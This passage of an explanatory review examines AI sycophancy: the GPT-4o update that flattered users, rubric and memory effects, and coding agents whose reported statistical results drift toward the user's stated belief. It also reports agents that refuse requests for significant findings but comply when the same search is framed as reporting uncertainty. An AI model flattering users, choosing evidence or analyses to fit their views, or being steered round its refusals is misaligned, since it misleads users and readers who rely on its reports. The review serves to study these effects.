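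Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that raters' preference for agreeable replies is weak and often strongest where agreement is appropriate, which counts against the simple explanation that raters teach models to flatter. Their figures for moral questions are less reassuring to an essayist. In Chatbot Arena, the gap in favor of the more agreeable reply was 19.6 points when the user made a contested moral or interpersonal claim, compared with 14.2 for valid factual claims. For moral claims that the grader judged invalid, it was 23.4 points. Community Alignment's annotators slightly preferred the less agreeable reply to such claims, by 2.3 points, so the result depends heavily on who does the rating and what they are asked to judge.

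Developers also use language models to rate replies against a written rubric, instead of relying on a person's taste. To test whether this could cause the same problem, Bhattacharjee and colleagues selected 20 values, such as supportiveness and empathy, that seemed likely to make a judge favour sycophancy. They had Claude Opus write the rubrics without mentioning sycophancy to it. The supportiveness rubric rewarded replies that "validate their views" and marked down those that "challenge the user's position".

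They then trained copies of a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, on a rubric for each value or a rubric for its opposite. After 1,000 training steps, the copies trained to show the values agreed inappropriately in 39.9 per cent of replies, compared with 36.9 per cent for those trained to show the opposites. The difference was in the same direction for all 20 values and grew during training. The effect is small, and 20 randomly chosen values produced effects in both directions, but this is causal evidence because only the rubric changed. The analysis of human choices is weaker evidence of causation because Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train a model on those choices.

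### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of training for approval going wrong is an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update combined several changes, including new ways of using feedback, memory and more recent data, each of which had looked beneficial when tested alone. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's replies. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check", and that the users' ratings probably amplified the shift because they sometimes favour agreeable replies.

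OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes how users soon found that ChatGPT praised virtually any idea they put to it and even supported delusions. OpenAI says the model also fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. On Sunday night the company tried to limit the damage by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

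OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. Its automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style, and none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI sided with the users and released the update. It had admitted in a shorter statement a few days earlier, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

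OpenAI hasn't published a test of each change on its own, so the episode doesn't prove that the thumbs-up data caused the problem. Whatever the cause, the trial with users was a poor safeguard, because a model that flatters people will do well in a trial that asks whether they like it. OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to hold back a model that behaves badly, even if users rate it well.

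### The forms agreement takes, and what memory adds

The GPT-4o update produced flattery that people could see and complain about, but much agreement is harder to notice. Bhattacharjee and colleagues classify inappropriate agreement by what the reply endorses (such as a factual claim, a moral framing or the user's own work) and by how the endorsement appears.

A reply to the voting essay would show *explicit agreement* if it said the state should fine people who don't vote, and *omission* if it left out the burden on the poor. A hedged reply might show *implicit agreement* by never questioning the author's conclusion. In *certainty matching*, the reply sounds as sure as the author does when she calls her case overwhelming. The list also includes changing position under pressure, unwarranted deference, and false balance towards people absent from the conversation. An author watching for compliments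 would miss most of these.

Memory makes such agreement more likely. Many assistants now keep a profile of the user or draw on earlier conversations. OpenAI noted that memory had sometimes made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested this on 14 models with 3,298 messages written to invite agreement. Each message came from an invented person, and the models received it with and without that person's profile and conversation history.

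A one-paragraph profile of the person, placed just before their message, raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 7.0 points on average. The rate rose in every model, but the increase was only 0.3 points in Claude Opus 4.6, compared with 21.4 in GPT-4o mini. A profile of someone else made little difference. When a long technical conversation separated the profile from the message, the total increase fell to 2.4 points. An earlier personal conversation without a profile raised the rate by 1.7 to 2.6 points, even when the conversation was someone else's.

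An author who has discussed her politics with an assistant for months may therefore get gentler criticism than a stranger would. The size of the effect is uncertain for her, because the profiles were synthetic and the messages were designed to provoke agreement. How open she seems to disagreement may matter more. Without a profile, the models agreed inappropriately with 34.2 per cent of messages that signalled little openness to disagreement and 14.0 per cent of those that signalled a lot.

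### Do users want an assistant that agrees?

If users reward agreement, developers have a commercial reason to supply it, in addition to a technical tendency to do so. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) compared four versions of GPT-5.4 mini. One had no special instructions. An "objective" version was told to judge claims on their merits and keep its position unless given a reason to change it. A mildly sycophantic version affirmed the user first and raised concerns gently, and a strongly sycophantic version was told to agree even against its own knowledge.

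In the writing study, 198 people each wrote two emails, a complaint about receiving the wrong headphones and one about noisy neighbours. They drafted each email alone, got feedback at least twice from one version of the assistant, and made all the revisions themselves. Another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, graded the drafts without being told which version had given the feedback. The table shows these results alongside the same four versions' results on two benchmarks.

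| | Objective | No special instructions | Mildly sycophantic | Strongly sycophantic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback became warmer when the user said "I wrote" the text (ties excluded) | 64.4% | 79.5% | 81.1% | 80.8% |
| Accuracy on factual questions after repeated pressure | 81.9% | 59.6% | 44.7% | 8.7% |
| Average gain in email score (0–5 scale) | 0.337 | 0.285 | 0.316 | 0.239 |
| Average words added to the email | 14.7 | 8.9 | 6.7 | 8.8 |

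People who used the objective version added more words than those who used the mildly sycophantic one, but the quality of their final emails did not differ significantly. This is weak evidence about essays, because a complaint about headphones needs a clear request and a suitable tone, and hardly anyone would fault it for ignoring the retailer's best reply. The scoring also covered only the writing and did not measure whether an author had dealt with an objection.

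The writing study did not report how people rated the assistants, but a separate experiment by Naveed and Fain did. In it, 200 people discussed three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard. On a five-point scale, they rated the objective version 3.76 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust, and the ordinary version, which had no special instructions, 4.41 and 4.26. They also found the objective version less respectful. Neither sycophantic version scored significantly better than the ordinary one, perhaps because that one was already so agreeable.

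Naveed and Fain acknowledge that people may have disliked the objective version's manner rather than its disagreement, because it was also told to be brief and to skip unnecessary praise. The finding therefore does not show that people prefer to be misled. The objective version also left people less sure of their opinion more often, in 13.9 per cent of its discussions compared with 3.6 per cent of the ordinary version's. Whether that loss of confidence was justified is unknown, because the questions had no agreed answers.

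Jason Lee's article *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (2026; roughly, "It is people who choose the AI that agrees") describes an experiment with similar results, which Braden Hall and William Hart published in *Computers in Human Behavior* in October 2026. Each of 438 participants chose a relationship problem that mattered to them and discussed it with a chatbot that validated their view, one that challenged it, or a popular chatbot with its usual settings. People enjoyed the validating chatbot more and were keener to use it again. Those who talked to the challenging one felt they had learned more and wrote longer, more developed replies. The popular chatbot had much the same effects as the validating one.

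Hall and Hart are inclined to think that chatbots side with their users because people want validation. Their results fit that view but can't establish it, because the experiment began with a chatbot that its developers had already trained. It also measured how much people wrote and how much they felt they had learned, which may not reflect better decisions. An author who writes a long reply to an objection may be rethinking her argument or just defending it.

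Agreeable assistants may also make critical people less appealing. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) concludes from five preregistered studies with 3,075 participants that sycophantic AI has this effect over time. The paper is about personal advice and support, but an author who gets used to an agreeable assistant might likewise find it more of an effort to deal with a sceptical colleague.

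Open flattery can backfire, though. In an experiment with 224 people, Sun and Wang (2025, *Be Friendly, Not Friends*) varied whether an assistant complimented the user and whether it moved towards the user's position. An assistant that did both seemed less authentic and lost trust, while one that moved towards the user in a neutral tone gained trust. For an essayist, an assistant that comes round to her thesis without flattering her is more worrying, because she has less reason to discount what it tells her.

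None of these experiments shows whether people reward agreement because they enjoy it or because they think the AI is correct. A registered study, *The supply and demand of AI sycophancy*, is designed to separate the two explanations. Participants answer multiple-choice questions, see an AI's answer to most of them, state how likely it is to be right, and rate it. The researchers vary when participants learn the correct answer. If people who already know they were wrong still give higher ratings to an AI that agreed with them, they are rewarding agreement itself.

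### Flattery, obedience or trust

An assistant could give the same reply for different reasons. Suppose the author sends it her essay and gets back four supporting points and no objections. The assistant may have learned in training that agreement earns a high score. It may have taken her message as a request for help defending her thesis. Or it may have accepted her word on something she was in a position to know, such as how her local court treats unpaid fines, and reasonably concluded that an objection no longer applied.

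An author can test whether an assistant is siding with her out of obedience by changing the request. She could ask one copy of the assistant for the best defence of compulsory voting and another to referee the same draft. If only the second copy raises objections, the first was arguing her side because she asked it to. Naveed and Fain found that an instruction to agree was enough to cut a model's accuracy under pressure from 59.6 to 8.7 per cent, while its score on neutral knowledge questions barely changed.

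Instructions don't fully explain why assistants side with the author. Without instructions, the same model matched the user's stated view on 71.7 per cent of the questions in one benchmark, where 50 per cent would be neutral. Even the objective version tended to give warmer feedback when the user had written the text. A model might interpret "I wrote this" as a request for encouragement, so a better test would have the author add that she wants every serious fault found before she submits the essay.

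An experimenter can test for trust by varying what the author tells the assistant. Evidence about the local court should change the assistant's assessment about as much whether it comes from the author or from an equally credible third party, while her fondness for the draft should change it very little. Yet when users of Naveed and Fain's ordinary version said that they really liked a text, its feedback became warmer in 94.7 per cent of the comparisons that were not ties. Trust is hard to accept as the explanation, because liking an argument is poor evidence that it is sound. Trust in the user also can't explain why a conversation with a different person made models more agreeable. But some deference does seem to be a general tendency to revise answers in response to the prompt, as Shapira and colleagues argue, rather than a specific tendency to please the user.

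To show that a model learned to flatter, developers have to change its training. They could train two copies on the same human choices, but remove from one set the cases in which raters rewarded agreement with a bad argument. If only the copy trained on the full set overpraised the voting essay, the removed cases would be the cause. If both copies overpraised it, developers would have to look for another cause, perhaps in their rubrics or in the text the model first learned from.

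## Which evidence and objections reach the author

An assistant can give an author four true and fairly stated reasons for compulsory voting and still mislead her about whether the policy is justified. If it picked them because they fit her thesis, it could have produced a similar list even if the thesis were wrong, so the list gives her very little evidence that the thesis is right.

### What four good reasons are worth

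Suppose the author starts out 60 per cent confident in her thesis. If it is true, 70 per cent of the relevant considerations favour it, compared with 40 per cent if it is false, since even bad policies have some advantages. A consideration drawn at random is therefore 0.7/0.4, or 1.75, times as likely to be favourable if the thesis is true as if it is false. Four favourable draws multiply her odds by 1.75⁴, or about 9.4. This raises the odds from 1.5 to about 14, and her confidence to 93 per cent.

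That would be correct if the assistant had drawn the four considerations at random, but it looked for favourable ones and would have returned four whether the thesis was true or false. The list is therefore not evidence for the thesis. She should stay at 60 per cent, and the 33-point increase is entrenchment.

Four unselected considerations might include two on each side. The probability that a consideration is unfavourable is 0.3 if the thesis is true and 0.6 if it is false, so this set multiplies her odds by 1.75² × 0.5², or about 0.77, and her confidence falls to 53 per cent. An even split counts slightly against her thesis because a true thesis would usually have more than half of the considerations on its side. Her four favourable reasons could also come from a pool of ten that contained six objections. Someone who saw all ten would end with about 18 per cent confidence in the thesis.

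Real considerations differ in weight and overlap with one another, so nobody could calculate these figures for an actual essay. The example also assumes that the assistant can always find four favourable points. If it searched hard and found only one, that would be evidence against the thesis. On a question as widely debated as compulsory voting, though, a model will rarely run out of favourable points.

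### An assistant that draws from the user's hypothesis

In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) turn this idea into a general model. A user has seen some initial evidence, *d*₀, and gives each hypothesis *h* a probability, *p*(*h* | *d*₀). She picks one hypothesis, *h*\*, with probability *p*(*h*\* | *d*₀), and tells the assistant. An unbiased assistant ignores *h*\* and draws the next piece of evidence from the world. As this evidence accumulates, her beliefs settle on the hypothesis that predicts it best, which is the true hypothesis if she has considered it.

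A sycophantic assistant instead draws from *p*(*d* | *h*\*), the evidence she would expect if her hypothesis were true. She doesn't know this and applies Bayes' rule as though the evidence came from the world. Each draw makes her more confident in *h*\*, although she chose it based on *d*₀ alone and has learned nothing about the world since.

In the model, however, the average belief across many users does not change. Suppose 100 authors are each 60 per cent confident that compulsory voting is justified. About 60 of them tell the assistant that they favour it, and 40 that they oppose it. Taken together, the evidence they receive has the distribution that their existing beliefs predicted, so their average belief stays at 60 per cent. After long conversations, about 60 authors are almost certain that the policy is right and 40 are almost certain that it is wrong. Real authors would probably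 all name the conclusion they think more likely, in which case the average would rise too.

The user in the model is a perfect Bayesian with one false belief, which is about where her evidence comes from. Nobody in the model engages in motivated reasoning, so an author who has trained herself out of myside bias would still be vulnerable.

The assistant in the model is also less selective than the one that returned four favourable reasons. Even if the thesis were true, 30 per cent of the considerations would go against it, so a typical reply of four would contain three points in favour and one objection. An author who took those four as random draws would go from 60 to 80 per cent confident in the thesis, so a reply can mislead her even when it includes an objection.

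### The rule-discovery experiment

Batista and Griffiths tested the model with a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1960. Participants see the numbers 2-4-6 and try to work out the rule behind them. In Wason's version, they proposed further sequences and learned whether each one fitted. People tended to propose sequences that matched their guess, such as 8-10-12 for "even numbers going up by two". These always fitted, because the real rule was just that the numbers increase. *Failing to Falsify* (2026) recounts that only 6 of Wason's 29 participants got the rule right on their first attempt, although 21 got it eventually.

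In the new version, an assistant running on GPT-5.1 supplied the sequences, and the rule was that all three numbers are even. In each of three rounds, the 557 participants saw a sequence, stated their hypothesis and rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be correct. The assistant's instructions varied between groups.

| What the assistant did | Participants who found the rule |
|---|---|
| Showed random even numbers, ignoring the hypothesis | 29.5% |
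| Chose even numbers that broke the hypothesis (2-8-14 for "increases by two") | 14.1% |
| Praised the participant's thinking, with no instruction on which numbers to choose | 11.8% |
| Chose even numbers that fitted the hypothesis (8-10-12) | 8.4% |
| Ran the game with no instruction on praise or numbers | 5.9% |

Confidence showed the opposite pattern. From the first round to the last, average confidence rose by 9.5 points among people who saw fitting sequences and by 5.4 points among those with the ordinary assistant. It fell by 20.6 points among people who saw sequences that broke their hypothesis and by 56.8 points among those who saw random ones.

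Batista and Griffiths conclude that the ordinary assistant was about as harmful as "explicit sycophantic prompting", by which they mean instructing the assistant to choose fitting sequences. The two groups were statistically equivalent in how often they found the rule and in how confident they were. Users of another assistant, which was told to flatter, found the rule twice as often as the ordinary assistant's users did, but with about a hundred people in each group, the difference is roughly six people and could easily be chance. The experiment suggests that the choice of examples matters more than the warmth of the reply.

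Random sequences also helped more than sequences picked to contradict the participant. Contradicting sequences did not help significantly more than confirming ones in statistical terms (14.1 against 8.4 per cent). This hints that an essayist might learn more from a fair sample of the considerations than from a list of objections to her current thesis, though a five-minute number puzzle is weak evidence about essays. Batista and Griffiths note that the task is abstract and the stakes are low, and that people may hold political views more firmly. An assistant discussing compulsory voting may also volunteer the standard objections, since they are common in the text it learned from.

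### How the question narrows the answer

The wording of an author's question can narrow the evidence before the assistant does anything. An author who types "How does compulsory voting reduce inequality?" is asking for one side of the subject.

Leung and Urminsky (2025), in *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, ran 21 studies of this effect with 9,906 participants. They first asked 768 people for their beliefs on six topics, including nuclear energy and crime rates, and then for a search term they would use to learn more. Most of the terms were neutral, but between 9 and 34 per cent, depending on the topic, leaned one way, and these tended to match what the person already believed. The correlations between beliefs and search terms were weak, from 0.13 to 0.24. When people chose a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about, the correlation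 was 0.34. Only 8 per cent of them said they had wanted to confirm their belief, and leaving those people out barely changed the result. So an author can search narrowly even when sincerely trying to learn the answer.

Leung and Urminsky tested the effect of narrow search terms by assigning them at random. People who googled "nuclear energy is good" ended up with opinions 1.39 standard deviations more favourable than people who googled "nuclear energy is bad", a very large difference. When other people read answers to the same two queries from ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, the difference was 0.50 standard deviations. On future crime rates, the difference was larger with ChatGPT (0.53) than with Google (0.29), so neither tool consistently had the smaller effect.

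ChatGPT's answers also mentioned the other side. When asked about the health benefits of caffeine, it added that too much can cause insomnia and nervousness. Readers' beliefs still moved in the direction of the query. The author's beliefs would move in much the same way after a reply with three points in favour and one against. This was an early model, and current assistants may say more about the other side.

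Narrow search explains only part of why people keep their views. In one study, half the participants chose their own search terms and the other half had to use "caffeine health benefits and risks". A one-point difference in belief before the search predicted a difference of 0.64 points afterwards among those who chose their own terms and 0.55 among those given the broad query. The broad query weakened the link between prior and later belief by about a seventh.

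Searching again didn't help, at least in a small study of 130 people, probably because the second query came from the same beliefs as the first. When people assigned to opposite terms considered beforehand how the opposite query might have changed their beliefs, the gap between them roughly halved. Changing the tool was simpler. Leung and Urminsky built two chatbots, one that gave the most relevant answer to a query and one that gave several perspectives at the same length. People who asked the second one how age affects thinking ended up with noticeably more positive beliefs, and they rated its answers just as useful and relevant. People who dislike an assistant that disagrees with them may not mind one that offers several perspectives. Leung and Urminsky did not check whose beliefs were more accurate.

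Conversation may make people's queries narrower. In an experiment reported in *Generative Echo Chamber?* (2024), the rate of confirmatory querying was 1.5 per cent among people using ordinary web search and 15 per cent among people using a conversational system. Adding references to the system's answers made no difference. People type keywords into a search engine but ask a chatbot whole questions, which have more room for an opinion.

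Newer research agents write their own queries and read dozens of sources. In an article for The Scholarly Kitchen, Avi Staiman and Hong Zhou, who both work in academic publishing, warn that an agent can still search within the user's framing, which it may also retain from earlier conversations, and rank supportive sources first. Retrieving more evidence, they argue, does not automatically broaden the question. Their warning comes from experience, and they do not measure how often this happens.

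### Literature reviews from two reading lists

An author who wants to know what scholars think about compulsory voting may ask for a literature review and trust it more than a list of arguments, because reviews are supposed to be neutral. In *Writing literature reviews with AI*, Lahlou, Gouttebroze and colleagues (2026) found that a model's review can favour one side even when no one asks for that. They used 280 papers on how food systems change, a subject they know well. The model rated the papers and chose the most relevant, the researchers made their own selection, and only about 20 per cent of the selections overlapped. The same model then wrote a review from each list, using the same prompt.

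The review of the sources the model selected was mainstream, technocratic and politically neutral. The review of the researchers' selection, which included more work from outside the dominant Western research community, was critical and attentive to power. Lahlou and colleagues had not asked for either orientation, and refining the prompt made the two reviews differ more. They attribute some of the difference to sycophancy, saying that commercial models take users further in whatever direction the models detect.

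But when the model chose the papers, it moved away from its users' outlook and towards the mainstream. A model that searches on its own might therefore give an author with an unorthodox thesis more opposing papers than she would have found herself. The same tendency would look like independent confirmation to an author whose thesis is conventional.

This is one comparison on one subject, and the people who judged the reviews had also chosen one of the reading lists. Their practical point is still hard to dispute, because both reviews seemed competent at first glance and only a reader who already knew the literature could notice what was missing. An author who asks for a review because she hasn't read that literature is badly placed to check it.

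### Choosing the analysis that fits

The author's main argument for compulsory voting fails if higher turnout among the poor doesn't change policy. To check whether it does, she may read published studies or, if she has data, ask an AI agent to analyse the data. A fifth of the 1,260 social scientists surveyed for Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) had adopted agents that write and run their own analyses.

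There is usually more than one defensible way to analyze such data. The analyst has to decide which countries and years to include, how to measure support for a policy, and what to control for. Each set of choices gives a different estimate, so the analyst can search among these analyses much as an assistant can search among considerations.

In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave survey data to agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and asked them whether immigration reduces public support for the welfare state. Some agents had a paragraph in their instructions stating a pro-immigration belief, and others had an anti-immigration one. All were told to analyse the data rigorously, and none was asked for a particular result. Each agent fitted ten statistical models in each of ten rounds, then chose one of the 100 to report.

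The two groups tended to report effects in opposite directions. Forty-two human teams had earlier analysed the same data, and the estimates of pro- and anti-immigration researchers differed by 2.8 percentage points of welfare support for each extra point in the immigrant share. The agents' estimates differed by 2.0 points, or 72 per cent as much. When Miao and colleagues shuffled the data so that immigration had no connection with attitudes, a gap of 0.8 points remained.

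According to the logs, the two groups' results were nearly identical in the first round and diverged as the agents decided what to try next. When a simple model gave a negative estimate, an anti-immigration agent recorded it as a consistent finding. A pro-immigration agent suspected that differences between countries had distorted an almost identical estimate, and added controls. Both responses are reasonable, but the agents scrutinized a result more when it went against their stated belief. They then widened the gap by choosing, from their 100 models, one that fitted that belief better than their average result did.

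Readers of the reports wouldn't have noticed this. An AI reviewer found no major methodological error in 86 per cent of the 160 analyses the agents produced on this and three other questions, and a majority of expert reviewers passed 31 of the 40 they examined. Each analysis took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68.

### Beliefs, instructions and refusals

A very similar experiment found that belief had almost no effect on the results. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code, running on Opus 4.7, and Codex, running on GPT-5.5, on the same immigration question. Telling the agents that they were social scientists who believed immigration strongly reduces support for social policies changed their methods but not their average estimates. The number of runs in which the agent declared the hypothesis supported rose from 2 to 5 out of 20 for Claude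 Code and from 3 to 4 out of 20 for Codex, which could be due to chance.

The different AI models probably don't fully explain why the two studies' results differ, because Miao and colleagues saw similar gaps with Codex on GPT-5.4. The task may matter more. Their agents saw every result, kept searching for ten rounds and had to report a single model out of 100, so even a mild preference had many chances to affect the outcome. Alizadeh and colleagues averaged over all the models an agent ran, which hides any favouritism in choosing one of them. They also compared a stated belief with no belief, whereas Miao and colleagues compared two opposed beliefs, which should produce a wider gap.

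Instructions had a much stronger effect than beliefs. When Alizadeh and colleagues told the agents to select the defensible results that best matched the hypothesis, Claude Code declared the hypothesis supported in 18 of 20 runs, up from 2 without the instruction. Its estimates hardly changed, but it got from them to a verdict differently. The instruction reduced how often it quoted a rule it had set in advance, from half of its conclusions to only two. One such rule required four of six estimates to be negative and significant. The instruction had little effect on Codex, which declared support in 5 runs, up from 3.

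Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) saw the same pattern in almost 5,000 analyses by four older models in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*. Calling a hypothesis plausible or implausible made a modest difference to how often agents judged it supported. The rate of "supported" verdicts differed by 34 to 66 percentage points, depending on the dataset, between agents told that the hypothesis was implausible and agents told to hunt for support. An automated auditor rejected more than half of the latter group's analyses, but the shift persisted among those that passed.

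Models sometimes refuse to help produce a preferred result. *Reporting Under Pressure* (Balani and Panda, 2026) describes an experiment by Asher and colleagues in which two coding agents reanalysed four published political-science datasets with null or near-null results. The agents rejected direct requests for significant findings as scientific misconduct, and their estimates stayed stable. But when the researchers presented the search for significant findings as a way of reporting uncertainty, the agents carried it out. An author is unlikely to ask openly for misconduct, so she may never trigger the refusal.

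More capable models can be more easily swayed by the result an author wants. In *Intelligence Without Integrity*, Allen and Peterson (2026) gave 14 models invented data on hospital mergers, so that the correct answer was known. The models most likely to find that answer under neutral instructions were often the most likely to abandon it when the request hinted at a different result. Allen and Peterson suggest that a model that finds more ways to analyse the data, and reads a request more closely, is better able to produce the result the request hints at.

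Agents can also reveal selection, because analyses now take so little effort to run. Miao and colleagues propose running many of them to map the results that reasonable analyses give, then measuring how extreme the reported result is. Their *m-value* is the probability that an analysis path would produce a claim at least as extreme. Of the human analyses of the immigration data, 13.5 per cent fell in the most extreme 5 per cent of this range. Selective reporting would explain the excess, but human teams may also analyse data differently from agents. Like the full pool of ten considerations, the m-value would show the author what the reported result was chosen from.

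### Asking only for objections

An author worried about this might instead ask the assistant to attack her evidence, which Balani and Panda also tested. They gave a model fixed summaries of statistical results under four different instructions and had another model judge the 480 reports it wrote. With a neutral request, only one report in 120 got the substance wrong. When told to search for any sign of significance, the model still almost never invented a positive finding, though it stated too confidently that an inconclusive small study had shown no effect. When told to be as "brutally critical as possible" and ignore anything favourable, it cast doubt on a real and consistent effect in 29 of 30 reports.

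A list of objections is also selected evidence. If the author who started at 60 per cent asks for four objections, gets them and treats them as random draws, her confidence falls to about 9 per cent. It should stay at 60 per cent, because the assistant could have found four objections whether or not she was right.

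## Whether essays written with AI become more one-sided

Writers can read good objections and still leave them out, as many of Wolfe and Britt's students did, so researchers have to examine the finished text to tell whether AI help makes essays one-sided. The main experiments that do this have not found that essays simply become more one-sided. Some essays gained arguments for the other side, while others stopped taking a side or moved towards a view the assistant had suggested.

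### Help at the start, help at the end

In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) asked 393 American crowdworkers to imagine they sat on a city council. A company had contaminated the city's water and offered to deal with the problem if the city dropped its lawsuits and gave up future claims. Participants had to decide whether to accept the offer and explain their decision in an essay, using only the seven documents provided. These included a government brochure on the chemical's toxicity, a leaked estimate of the clean-up costs, a union resolution supporting the deal and a campaign pamphlet opposing it.

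About half the participants had 10 minutes and the rest had 30. In an untimed pilot, people had taken 20 minutes on average. Zhi and colleagues also randomly assigned when each person could use a GPT-4o chatbot loaded with all the documents. Some had it only for the first third of their time, some only for the final third, some throughout, and some never.

The scoring used an existing list of the valid arguments that the documents support. An essay earned a point for each argument on the list, each explicit reference to a document and each judgement of a document's trustworthiness. It lost a point for each fabrication, writing error or repeated argument. The *myside bias score* was the difference between the number of valid arguments for the deal and the number against it, regardless of which side had more. An essay with five arguments against and one in favour would score 4, and one with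 three on each side would score 0. A language model did the counting. One of the researchers also scored 100 participants' essays by hand, and agreed with the model on 94.7 per cent of the decisions about whether an argument was present.

| | First third | Throughout | Final third | No chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essay score, 10 minutes | 3.80 | 3.49 | 1.86 | 2.75 |
| Valid arguments, 10 minutes | 3.72 | 3.26 | 2.58 | 3.03 |
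| Myside bias, 10 minutes | 3.13 | 2.63 | 2.03 | 2.49 |
| Essay score, 30 minutes | 4.51 | 4.71 | 5.77 | 5.76 |
| Valid arguments, 30 minutes | 4.56 | 4.42 | 5.25 | 5.12 |
| Myside bias, 30 minutes | 3.79 | 3.34 | 3.42 | 4.41 |

With only 10 minutes to write, people who had the chatbot from the start wrote significantly better essays than people who got it at the end, but not significantly better than people who never had it. With 30 minutes the order reversed, and those who began alone scored about a point higher. None of the differences at 30 minutes was significant on its own, so the overall reversal is clearer than the result for any one group.

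The myside bias scores are more directly relevant. Among people given 30 minutes, those who had the chatbot late or throughout scored significantly lower than those who never had it. But having fewer arguments can by itself lower an essay's score. An essay with one argument for one side and none for the other scores 1, while a fairer essay with six arguments for and three against scores 3. Zhi and colleagues give this as the reason for the lower score of people who had the chatbot throughout, who also made fewer arguments.

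The published averages give a rough estimate of how many arguments an essay made for the side it favoured less. If every argument on the list counts for one side or the other, this number is half the difference between the essay's total and its bias score. For people who worked for 30 minutes without the chatbot, it was (5.12 − 4.41)/2, or about 0.4. It was also 0.4 for those who had the chatbot in the first third of that time, 0.5 for those who had it throughout, and 0.9 for those who had it in the final third. Late access roughly doubled the number of opposing arguments, although essays still averaged less than one. Nobody has tested these derived figures for significance. In the 10-minute groups, the number was about 0.3 regardless of access.

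By the same arithmetic, unaided writers with 30 minutes made two more arguments than those with 10, and almost all of the extra arguments supported the side that already had more. This is what Mercier and Sperber's theory predicts for people who reason alone.

### What the late users asked for

Forty-eight people got the chatbot for the last 10 of their 30 minutes, and 15 of them reduced their myside bias score in that time. The eight people who had written only arguments against the deal added an average of 2.22 arguments in its favour that had also appeared in the chatbot's replies.

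One participant read the documents, made a decision and wrote the essay before asking the chatbot whether the city should accept or reject the offer. The reply listed arguments on both sides. The participant wanted the pros and cons "to strengthen my argument", but used them to add a passage about immediate financial relief and an end to litigation, which supported the side the essay had left out. The chatbot may have covered both sides because the question didn't reveal what the participant had decided.

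Few of the late users seem to have looked for objections. The most common use, described by 31.3 per cent, was getting reassurance about arguments they had already formed. Another 27.1 per cent checked facts or resolved uncertainties, and 20.8 per cent used the chatbot to organise the pros and cons. An assistant that mentions both sides by default can therefore help a writer who only wants confirmation. This assistant could hardly avoid mentioning both, since it worked from a small set of documents built to contain them.

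People with continuous access to the chatbot saw the most arguments. Over 30 minutes, its replies to them contained 6.73 valid arguments on average, compared with 3.65 for the late users, but their essays contained fewer than the late users' essays did. They also opened fewer documents while writing than people without the chatbot (2.42 against 3.63) and could recall less of what the documents said. Zhi and colleagues suspect that early help makes people stick to their first thoughts. Most of these writers had used the chatbot to summarise and clarify rather than to do the task for them, which seems a responsible way to begin.

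The experiment is good evidence that timing matters, but weaker evidence about entrenchment. Participants had no prior opinion about the fictional town's water, so even the late users had held their view for only 20 minutes, whereas the voting essay's author has held hers for years. An essay also gets full credit on the bias score for mentioning an opposing argument, even if the writer doesn't try to answer it.

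### Essays that decline to take a side

An essay's stance, or its position on the question, can also change. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) recruited 100 people to write about whether money leads to happiness. They randomly assigned 45 to write without AI and let the other 55 use GPT-4o mini however they liked.

Abdulhai and colleagues put 28 of the 55 participants in a light-use group because the model had generated less than 40 per cent of their text, according to the participants' own estimates and their conversation logs. These people mostly asked for information or advice, and 12 refused to let the model write any of the essay. The other 27 participants relied on it heavily. Another model then classified each essay as for, against or neutral.

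Neutral essays were 68.9 per cent more common among the heavy users than among people who wrote without AI. This is a relative increase, so if 30 in every 100 unaided essays were neutral, about 51 in every 100 of the heavy users' essays would be. Heavy users also said their essays were less creative and less in their own voice, but they were about as satisfied with them as the unaided writers were with theirs.

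This looks like the opposite of entrenchment, because using the model seems to have led people to take no position. The study can't establish that, because participants were randomly given access to the model but chose how heavily to use it. Someone with no firm opinion about money and happiness has more reason to let the model write the essay, and might have written a neutral one anyway. Abdulhai and colleagues conclude that the essays fail to convey what the users really think, but they didn't record anyone's opinion beforehand. The question also suits a middle answer, since "it depends" is easier to defend on money and happiness than on whether a state should fine non-voters.

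The conversations in the light-use group show how the same model could give one-sided help. One participant asked, "How does money lead to happiness?" The reply listed seven ways, followed by a short caveat that the benefit levels off above a certain income. The participant then asked how money eases stress, received eight more benefits, and wrote an essay arguing that money makes life much better for people who already have a good family around them. Another participant submitted a draft arguing that money does not bring happiness, and the reply affirmed the argument and elaborated on it. Both writers kept their own conclusions. Essays written mostly by the model were more often neutral, but when an author brought a view or a leading question, the model's replies kept to that view or framing.

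### When a model edits an existing argument

Abdulhai and colleagues also looked at drafts that already had a conclusion. In 2021, before ChatGPT existed, 86 university students had written newspaper-style essays for or against self-driving cars, then revised them after receiving an expert's comments. The researchers gave the same first drafts and comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, with instructions ranging from general revision to correcting grammar.

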